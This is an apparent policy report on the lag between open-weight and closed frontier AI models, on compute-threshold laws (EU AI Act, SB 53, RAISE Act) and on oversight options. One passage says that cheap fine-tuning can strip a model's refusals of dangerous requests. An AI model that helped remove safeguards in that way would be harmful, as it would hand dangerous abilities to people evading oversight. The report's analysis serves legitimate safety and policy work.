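| Length of tasks, 2026 | leading open models | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| US government tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | Digital Watch |
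| US government tests, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 6 | CAISI |
| UK government cyber tests, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |
| Cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6 to 7 | Barry |

Most of these figures fall between three and seven months. The true lag is longer, because the figures count from a closed model's public release, and by then companies often have a better model in-house. Popular benchmarks may also overstate how good open models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores.

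Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is a good example of uneven ability. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest closed models at cyber tasks.

There is little sign that the gap is closing. On Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025, compared with four months in early 2026. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI infrastructure, extended the trend on a single benchmark and projected that the gap would close around December 3, 2026. The post does not treat this as a serious forecast, because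 the average gap over 18 benchmarks was flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

Even keeping the gap constant is an achievement for the followers, because the leaders' computing budgets have been rising about three- or fourfold a year.

### What people do with the weights

Adapting an open-weight model takes a small fraction of the computing used to train it. AI Singapore, a government-backed program, adapts models for Southeast Asian languages under the name SEA-LION. It made the 70-billion-parameter version by training Meta's Llama further on 200 billion tokens of text and millions of example instructions. This took about 76,000 GPU-hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. The Swiss team used about 6 million to train Apertus, a model of the same size, from scratch, so adapting Llama took little more than 1 percent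 as much computing.

A smaller SEA-LION model, built on Google's Gemma, took 1,350 GPU-hours, or about a week on eight H100s. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that costs about $3,700.

Alibaba said in early 2025 that outside developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from its Qwen family. A count like that includes hobby projects and copies compressed to run on smaller machines, so it overstates serious use. But by August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, thought that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much money, whereas they said nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work the year before.

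The largest models are open in a narrower sense. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they fill 1,400 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. A user needs at least 18 H100s just to load the model, or three of the usual eight-GPU servers:

24 GPUs × $2.74 × 24 hours ≈ $1,600 a day

Almost everyone who wants to use this model will rent the machines or pay a company that runs it, which isn't always cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task in July, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04.

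Outsiders also can't learn how to build such a model from its open weights. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. A company can adapt the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro but can't repeat the training.

### Why followers keep up without catching up

Pilz and colleagues offer a way to think about this. In their model, money turns into performance in two steps:

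performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h gives the number of operations that money buys, which rises as chips improve. The function f_a gives the performance those operations achieve, which rises as algorithms improve.

An improvement in either function makes last year's performance cheaper (the access effect) and provides better performance for last year's budget (the performance effect). The two effects occur together unless performance reaches a ceiling.

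Pilz and colleagues also give some idea of the speed. The computing that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years. The computing needed to reach 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months:

2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 1.4 × 2.5 ≈ 3.6-fold a year

The cost of training language models seems to have fallen about as fast. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the start-up MosaicML said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

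The table assumes a threefold improvement and compares a developer that spends $5 million on a training run every year with one that spends $500 million. It converts each year's spending into its first-year equivalent. The last column shows the result if the larger developer also raises its spending 2.4-fold a year, the rate at which the cost of leading runs has grown since 2016.

| Year | $5 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million, rising 2.4-fold a year |
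|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 | $15 million | $1.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 2 | $45 million | $4.5 billion | $26 billion |
| 3 | $135 million | $13.5 billion | $187 billion |
| 4 | $405 million | $40.5 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| 5 | $1.2 billion | $121.5 billion | $9.7 trillion |

The smaller developer matches the larger one's first model when 5 × 3^t = 500:

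t = ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

After 4.2 years, the smaller developer can train a model that only the richest could afford at the start. The larger developer is still 100 times ahead if its budget stays the same, and about 4,000 times ahead if its budget grows to about $20 billion for a single run. That growth doesn't delay the smaller developer in reaching the old level, but it adds more than five months to the smaller developer's lag each year.

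The value of a better model depends on the job. Pilz and colleagues note that a modest language model may already catch most harmful phrases in a content filter, so a better one adds little. In financial trading or a court case, where one side gains what the other loses, even a small lead can be worth a great deal.

The example gets one thing badly wrong, because it predicts a lag of more than four years and the measured lag is a few months. Many followers spend more than $5 million. They also get much more out of each operation than the leaders did, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest:

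| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Epoch AI's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Epoch AI calls the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the scores have margins of error of several points, so the last four models are hard to tell apart. Still, Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the compute. If ordinary progress cuts the compute needed threefold a year, it accounts for a factor of about 1.7 over that period, which leaves a factor of six or seven unexplained.

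Part of it is probably that followers can skip experiments the leaders have already paid for. Another part may be distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale to build Kimi K3, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at cyberattacks. This would make sense if Fable refuses to write such attacks, since Kimi K3 couldn't have learned from answers Fable didn't give. But this is weak evidence, because a developer that cared less about cybersecurity would produce the same pattern.

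Secrecy makes it harder for followers to catch up. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone benefits from better algorithms, but then note that the leading companies increasingly keep theirs secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023. Chinese developers have partly made up for this by publishing their own methods, as DeepSeek did with V3.

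### Renting chips across borders

Renting has made the clearest difference for developers who aren't allowed to buy advanced chips. US rules bar Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China. But Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, explained that until November 2026 US law didn't stop a cloud company from renting the same chips to a Chinese customer over the internet. A Beijing developer could therefore use a GPU in Thailand that it could not have imported. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that a US agency began mapping these rentals after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

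Most of what outsiders know about Moonshot comes from accusations and leaks. Kratsios said Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He said this broke US export rules, although it is less clear that renting the chips alone did.

In November 2026, reporters found Moonshot looking for chips in several other places. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes a search mainly for inference capacity, though Moonshot also asked about training clusters. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, covered documents that Bloomberg obtained about a deal for 32 servers in China with banned chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight GPUs per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, far fewer than DeepSeek used for V3.

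In a much larger deal, Moonshot agreed to pay $150 million for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the $11 an hour that SpaceX was asking for each such chip, the money would buy about 14 million chip-hours, five times as many as DeepSeek-V3's training took, and on much faster chips. Moonshot dropped the deal the same week the US announced a rule against remote access.

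Reuters reported that, besides Moonshot, a major Chinese cloud company had discussed reserving capacity abroad and smaller labs were considering the same in Southeast Asia. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) stresses that the report relies on three unnamed sources.

None of these reports establishes that a particular model was developed on a rented foreign cluster, and Kratsios said only "likely". Still, companies don't offer $150 million for something that makes no difference to them, and Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if Moonshot used rented chips only for inference, they would free its chips at home for training. So renting abroad quite likely helped at least one Chinese developer get within a few months of the frontier. The Indonesian deal also shows how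 quickly a government can take such access away.

### Training over the internet

Some researchers hope to avoid large clusters by training one model on machines in many places. The obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training the chips combine their proposed changes to the parameters after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters and four bytes per number, that means sending 288 gigabytes, which takes about 38 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. The computation for each step might take less than a minute.

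In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a hundred steps or more before the sites average their changes. The sites can save more time by sending only the largest changes and rounding the numbers. The copies drift apart a little between exchanges, which lowers quality somewhat, but less than one might expect.

The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. In March 2026 a group called Covenant AI described a much larger run, Covenant-72B. Participants could join or leave while the model learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. The group called it the largest collaborative run of its kind up to that time:

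6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

This is about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's training compute and roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. By compute, training over the internet in early 2026 was about where the leading developers had been in 2020.

Pooling machines doesn't save much money either. A run of that size takes about 400,000 hours on H100s at a third of their top speed, and a single cluster from one provider could have done it for about $1.1 million. Pooling makes sense for groups that have GPUs in different places or don't want to depend on one provider. Large companies can use the same methods to connect their own data centers, and Google had already trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023. If the methods improve, they may help the largest developers at least as much as the volunteers.

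### How much of this came from renting?

A strong model became cheaper to train mainly because it takes less calculation. Renting a cluster for GPT-4's final run would have cost about $80 million. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's would cost about $13 million at October 2026 prices, again at a third of top speed:

$80 million ÷ $13 million ≈ 6 ≈ 3.6 (fewer operations) × 1.7 (cheaper computing)

The estimate is rough, but it probably understates the role of better methods, since Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than GPT-4. The 1.7 comes partly from better chips, which would also have helped a developer that owned its machines, so it can't all be credited to the cloud.

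Renting lets a developer train a model without buying the cluster first. For a run like DeepSeek-V3's, that could mean spending $5.6 million instead of something like $125 million. Thinking Machines, which reportedly signed a deal with Google Cloud in 2025, is a better example than DeepSeek because it had its own competitive model within about a year and a half of its founding. Alibaba reportedly paid for part of its stake in Moonshot with credits for its cloud, much as American cloud companies did with their partners. These companies probably needed to rent, but each also needed very large investments and expert staff.

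Open release accounts for nearly all of the widening among people who adapt models. The team in Singapore got about 99 percent of the computing in its 70-billion-parameter model from Meta for free and needed to supply only the last 1 percent, which any team can rent. Howard's 2018 prediction has come true for people who adapt models, and on a larger scale than he described, since they now start from language models that cost millions of dollars to train.

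Distillation's contribution is the hardest to estimate because the companies that rely on it have good reasons not to disclose it. It could account for much of the factor of six or seven between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, or for very little of it.

Several of these gains depend on companies that could change their minds. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro under its own license and could keep its next model closed. Interconnects expects the Chinese open-weight labs to be the first to have trouble raising money, and expects this to affect their models three to nine months later. If companies stopped releasing open weights and the leading labs also stopped others from copying their models' answers, a new team would have only rented chips, published research and its own ideas. With $5 million a year, its wait would be much closer to the four years in the example than to the three months of December 2026.

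## How many developers must safety policy cover?

Safety policy has to cover anywhere from a handful of companies to many thousands of people, depending on the danger. A rule about abilities no AI model has had before needs to cover only the companies that could train the world's best model, of which there were three to six in late 2026. A rule about abilities the leaders already had a year ago has to cover dozens of developers, plus anyone who downloads an open-weight model and modifies it. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have mostly sorted developers by training compute, which works fairly well for the leaders but increasingly badly for everyone behind them.

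### Who could train the best model?

A developer that wants to lead needs a recent model close to the top and enough compute to build a better one. Six companies have a reasonable claim to at least one of these:

| Developer | Country | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 1.19 million | Its Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score in Raschka's comparison of December 2026 |
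| OpenAI | United States | 1.74 million | It used more compute than any other developer and planned to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | United States and United Kingdom | 1.58 million | Its parent owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute |
| Meta | United States | 1.00 million | It has the chips, but its models have trailed those of the three companies above |
| xAI | United States | 0.62 million | It trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations, but later rented a whole data center to Anthropic |
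| Moonshot AI | China | unknown | Its Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models |

Safety policy should cover at least Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If it covered every developer with at least half the compute of the largest, it would also include Meta but not xAI, though Epoch AI's range for Meta's compute is so wide that Meta might fall below the threshold too.

Moonshot is the hardest developer to classify as a leader or a follower. Its model is close to the frontier, but all Chinese companies together owned only about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, fewer than Anthropic alone was using. If Moonshot also trained on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, as the White House alleges, it would have no better model to learn from once it took the lead. Moonshot is probably a very good follower, and a government that plans only for American leaders would be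 taking a small but real risk.

Two groups of plaintiffs drew up similar lists of defendants in the autumn of 2026. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports an antitrust suit against those four companies (SpaceXAI was formerly xAI). In November, four nonprofits sued the same companies and Meta, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). Neither group named any other American company, though the lists are weak evidence about the rest of the world because plaintiffs choose defendants that a US court can reach.

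Several other developers train large models and follow the leaders more or less closely, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and Amazon, Thinking Machines and Reflection in the United States. That probably makes about a dozen developers within a year of the best models, nearly all of them American or Chinese.

### The EU's line at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Its stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose advanced abilities could do serious harm across the European market. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The European Commission can also add a smaller model, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Developers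 of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

At October 2026 prices, renting enough H100s for 10^25 operations costs about $23 million if they average a third of their top speed. Many companies can afford that. When the EU agreed on the 10^25 figure in 2023, only a few models had reached it.

The stricter duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers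 from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary as the technology changes. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported revising the threshold and letting companies rebut the presumption. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, mainly postponed duties for high-risk uses of AI, and its published summary mentions no new compute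 threshold.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. About 26 companies were on the first list, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Four of the five American companies in the table above have accepted that chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers have not, but they still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe. The number of signatures is a poor guide to how many developers the safety rules reach, because many of the others who signed, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are unlikely to train a model with anything near 10^25 operations.

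### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has "trained or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). The definition applies whether or not the model is still among the best, and later training by the same developer counts toward the total.

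All of these developers have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. "Large" frontier developers, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year, must also publish their method for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. *California SB 53* (2025) limits "catastrophic" to events such as an attack with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or a single incident that does more than $1 billion of damage.

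The duty to report on internal models fills a gap in the EU's AI Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before selling them. Leading developers' best models usually spend some months at that stage.

The revenue test is harder to defend on safety grounds. A start-up could raise $2 billion, spend $230 million of it on a run of 10^26 operations and have almost no revenue. It would face only the lighter duties, though its model would be no less dangerous than the same model from Google. Lawmakers usually exempt small companies because paperwork costs them proportionally more, but a company that can pay for such a run can also pay for a few safety staff.

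New York's RAISE Act started out differently but ended up as nearly the same law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It also covered cheaper models that a developer had distilled from one of these, which would have made it the only one of the three laws aimed directly at fast followers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

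She and the legislature then agreed on amendments that copied California's definitions, and she signed them on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final definition of a frontier model relies on compute alone, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to IRMI. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

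| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | every developer above the line | those with revenue over $500 million | those with revenue over $500 million |
| Status in December 2026 | regulators can fine companies | in force | takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Highest fine | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

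A $1 million fine would equal about 13 minutes of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter rate. A fine of 3% of annual revenue, based on the same quarter, would be about $2 billion.

The federal government may override both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies have to win in court or persuade Congress to act. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a three-year override, which one safety group thought did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).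 A Senate draft from September would replace state laws with stronger rules that give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither draft had become law by early December, so the state laws stand.

### Strong models below the line

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that training compute has become a worse guide to a model's ability since legislators chose these thresholds. Grok 4 is above every threshold. GPT-5, at about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU's but may be below the American one. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored close to GPT-5 but are below both.

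OpenAI can't escape the American laws this way, because it had already trained GPT-4.5. Even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for that run, with chips at a third of their top speed, it passes the line:

40,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

Followers are the larger problem, because a developer that has only ever trained efficient models may never meet the definition, however good its models are. The Commission can designate such a model under the AI Act, but it must first find the model and make the case for designating it. A compute threshold puts that work on the developer. Raising the EU's threshold, as France and Germany wanted, would exempt some companies whose models pose little danger but would not close this gap.

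### How many models will cross the lines?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They then assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training models for release, and divided that among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions, which produced these median forecasts and 90 percent ranges:

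| | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 | 23 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10^26 | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| All models above 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 31 | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The top three rows are running totals, while the last row counts one year's releases. The difference is still large when both are counted by year. In the median forecast, 48 new models pass 10^25 in 2028, but only 15 come within a factor of ten of the largest.

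These figures are for models, and most developers release several. If the average developer had released four of the 77, about 19 developers would be above the EU's line at the end of 2026. Some of the models may fall outside the Act because they only make images or because their developers don't offer them in Europe. On the other hand, Kumar and Manning left out companies that might legally count as developers because they modify someone else's model. They also used a database of notable models that misses some smaller ones, so their medians are probably somewhat low for a given amount of compute.

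Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their ranges. This test is weaker than it sounds because they took their assumptions from the same years. A more important assumption is the share of a year's training compute that the largest run will take. If it takes half, at most two developers can work at that scale, while at 5 percent there is room for twenty. Kumar and Manning expected the share to be fairly small because newcomers such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral were joining the leaders. But Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's team a year earlier, and xAI has since rented out much of its hardware. If fewer developers train the largest models than they assumed, fewer models will cross the lines.

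### A fixed line and a moving one

Why does a fixed threshold catch more developers every year even if none of them gains on the leader? Suppose the law sets the line at 10^26 operations, the leader has just reached it, and everyone's compute grows fourfold a year. A follower uses a sixteenth as much compute as the leader. It reaches the line after

t = ln 16 ÷ ln 4 = 2 years

| Year | Leader's run | Follower's run | Fixed line | Line at a tenth of the leader's run |
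|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 6.25 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

The follower is still 16 times behind the leader in year two, and a threshold set at a tenth of the leader's run would never cover it. Kumar and Manning analyze this alternative. A regulator could announce the size of the largest known run every three months and apply extra rules to any new model within a factor of ten of it. The number of models to supervise would then stay about the same from year to year, which makes staffing easier to plan.

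But whether the rules can safely leave out the follower depends on what they are for. If the leader's model in year zero could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a follower's equally able model can do the same harm, however far ahead the leader is by then. A fixed line fits this kind of danger better, while a moving line suits dangers that come with being the first or the strongest, such as a model that behaves in ways nobody has seen before, or a company that gains an ability its competitors and its government lack.

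Better methods make even the fixed line late. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the follower matches the leader's original model when 4^t × 3^t = 16:

t = ln 16 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 1.1 years

It would do so with only about 2.9 × 10^25 operations and would not cross the legal threshold for almost another 11 months. The threshold would have to fall every year to track a fixed level of danger, though regulators have mostly discussed raising it. Lowering it would make the number of developers above it rise even faster than Kumar and Manning forecast.

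A moving line also has practical defects. A company planning a run can't be sure whether the rules will apply, because a competitor may finish a larger one first. By Epoch AI's estimates, a tenth of Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10^25 operations, so the rules would have just covered GPT-5. After a single run twice the size of Grok 4, they would no longer have covered a new, equally capable model of GPT-5's size. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, and most companies keep that secret. A legal duty to report it to the regulator would solve this with little added burden.

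### People who modify open-weight models

No compute threshold covers most people who modify a model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, reprinted in PPC Land (2025), generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24, which would cost about $7.6 million in rented H100s at October 2026 prices. Adapting AI Singapore's small SEA-LION model took about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, some 2,000 times fewer than the cutoff.

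In California and New York, a company that modifies a model counts as a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself, which would cost over $200 million.

This makes sense for almost everyone it exempts. A hospital that trains a model on its own records, or a team that teaches a model Malay, creates no catastrophic risk, and a duty to file safety reports would stop many such projects. But the same few days of cheap training can teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Someone who does that to a strong open-weight model gets dangerous abilities for perhaps a few thousand dollars, and no frontier law applies to the result.

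No regulator could check every modified model. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 100,000 published versions, and people who modify models to cause harm don't publish them. But before release only one company holds the weights, so a regulator can require it to test the model on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards, and to withhold the weights if the results are bad enough. EU law already allows for something like this, because its duties for systemic-risk models also apply to open-weight models.

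However, most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The Commission could order Moonshot or Z.ai to stop offering a model in the EU, but anyone in Europe could still find a copy hosted elsewhere. Safety policy for strong open-weight models must therefore cover about half a dozen developers, most of them beyond the reach of Western inspectors, and an unknown number of users after each release. Checks on cloud customers might catch some users who rent machines to run the largest models.

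### The case for inspecting a few companies

Many people who work on AI safety welcome a concentrated industry because it is easier to monitor. An agency with 60 technical inspectors, for example, could place ten at each of the six companies that might lead, where they could learn how the company trains and tests its models. If the agency had to cover the 77 models in the median forecast for 2026, it would have less than one inspector per model.

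The leading companies are also the right place to look for new dangers because, as Pilz and colleagues note, those with the most compute tend to reach new abilities first. If inspectors find that a leader's unreleased model can design a pathogen, governments learn of the danger before anyone else has such a model. In Europe, the AI Office has begun questioning these companies. In September 2026, Amodei asked for third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that the labs can coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*).

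Competitors need a waiver because antitrust law restricts agreements to hold back a product, even when the reason is safety. Nine days after Constantin's article, AP reported on the lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development. The plaintiffs say this may have harmed paying subscribers. These are allegations, but they show the legal risk for labs that want to agree on a pause. If a government set the same limits by law, the companies wouldn't need an agreement among themselves.

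Critics reply that inspection covers only the short time before an ability spreads. They are right, and this limits what inspection can do about misuse. It matters less for a model that its own developer can't control, because that danger exists inside the company from the first day, and ten well-informed inspectors there might prevent an accident. A more serious weakness is that the six companies are in at least two rival countries. American inspectors can't visit Moonshot, and an American company has a reason to resist delays if it expects a Chinese competitor to carry on.

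### The case for preparing society

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to eight months on most tests. If this gap holds and an inspector discovers a new ability in a closed model in January, a model with a similar ability will be available for download sometime between April and September. Rules for developers cannot recall the weights after that.

People who start from this fact want governments to spend the time on defense. Software companies can use the leading models to find and fix flaws in their programs before attackers have equally good tools. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for parts of dangerous viruses, and health agencies can test sewage for new diseases. These measures work against any developer's model, including models from countries that ignore the rules, and most are useful even if the AI danger proves smaller than feared.

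The best objection is that a few months may not be enough. Programmers can fix a flaw in a widely used web browser within days, but hospitals and power companies often take years to replace old equipment. New vaccines and the factories to make them also take longer than eight months, and some attacks may be much easier to carry out than to stop. Preparation also does not stop a developer from misusing its own model or losing control of it.

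The two approaches depend on each other more than their supporters sometimes admit. Defenders need early warning of what to prepare for, and they can get it only from someone who sees the leaders' models before release. The leaders can give defenders more time by guarding their weights and making their models harder to copy through distillation. Nobody knows how much more time, because nobody outside the followers knows how much of their progress depends on copying.

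### The case against relying on a few companies

When a regulator oversees only a few rich companies, those companies can also influence the regulator. They know far more about their models than officials do, and they can hire officials away or threaten to withdraw a product. The laws described above became milder before taking effect. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 before he signed SB 53, New York cut its fines by 90 percent, and France and Germany asked for a higher EU threshold to help local companies.

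None of this proves capture. The Commission has kept its threshold so far despite the pressure, and Bengio, who has called for strong rules on AI, also wanted it revised. Hochul's complaint about vague wording was fair for a law with heavy penalties, and a company that operates in both states benefits from a single definition. Still, both states chose to put heavier duties on fewer companies, with fines those companies would hardly notice.

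The deeper worry is that a few companies could gain power over everyone else. If a single lab had AI that did the work of thousands of expert programmers, lawyers and political strategists, and no one else had anything close, its managers could outcompete other companies and put heavy pressure on a government. An antitrust waiver might make this worse by letting the companies with the most to gain meet in private to decide how fast everyone may develop AI. Critics of concentration would prefer more developers, so that no single one gets far ahead.

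Adding developers might not help, however. If there were ten frontier labs, each would have less power, but each would also have more competitors to fear and less reason to delay a risky release. They could also lobby together through a trade association, as banks do. Transparency rules seem more promising because they help regardless of the number of companies. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and requires the largest developers to publish their safety methods. Outside evaluators could report to a legislature as well as to the company, and an antitrust waiver could require companies to publish their agreements.

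The Senate draft would let federal officials block a model they consider unsafe. With so few companies to supervise, officials could easily use that power well, but an administration could just as easily abuse it to favor one company or punish another. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring officials to publish their reasons and by letting companies appeal quickly to a court.

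## Can cloud companies help to enforce safety rules?

A regulator with 60 inspectors can't monitor thousands of developers, but nearly all of those developers need chips, and five companies own most of the world's supply. Cloud companies know who their customers are and how many chips each one rents. If the law required it, a few of them could use this information to watch for dangerous projects on a government's behalf, much as banks watch for money laundering. This could work fairly well for large training runs on rented machines. But small jobs are hard to tell apart from other customers' work, and about half of the compute at the frontier belongs to companies that train on their own chips, so no outside cloud company could watch them.

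### What the proposal asks of providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that companies supplying AI computing should secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers say and help to enforce the rules.

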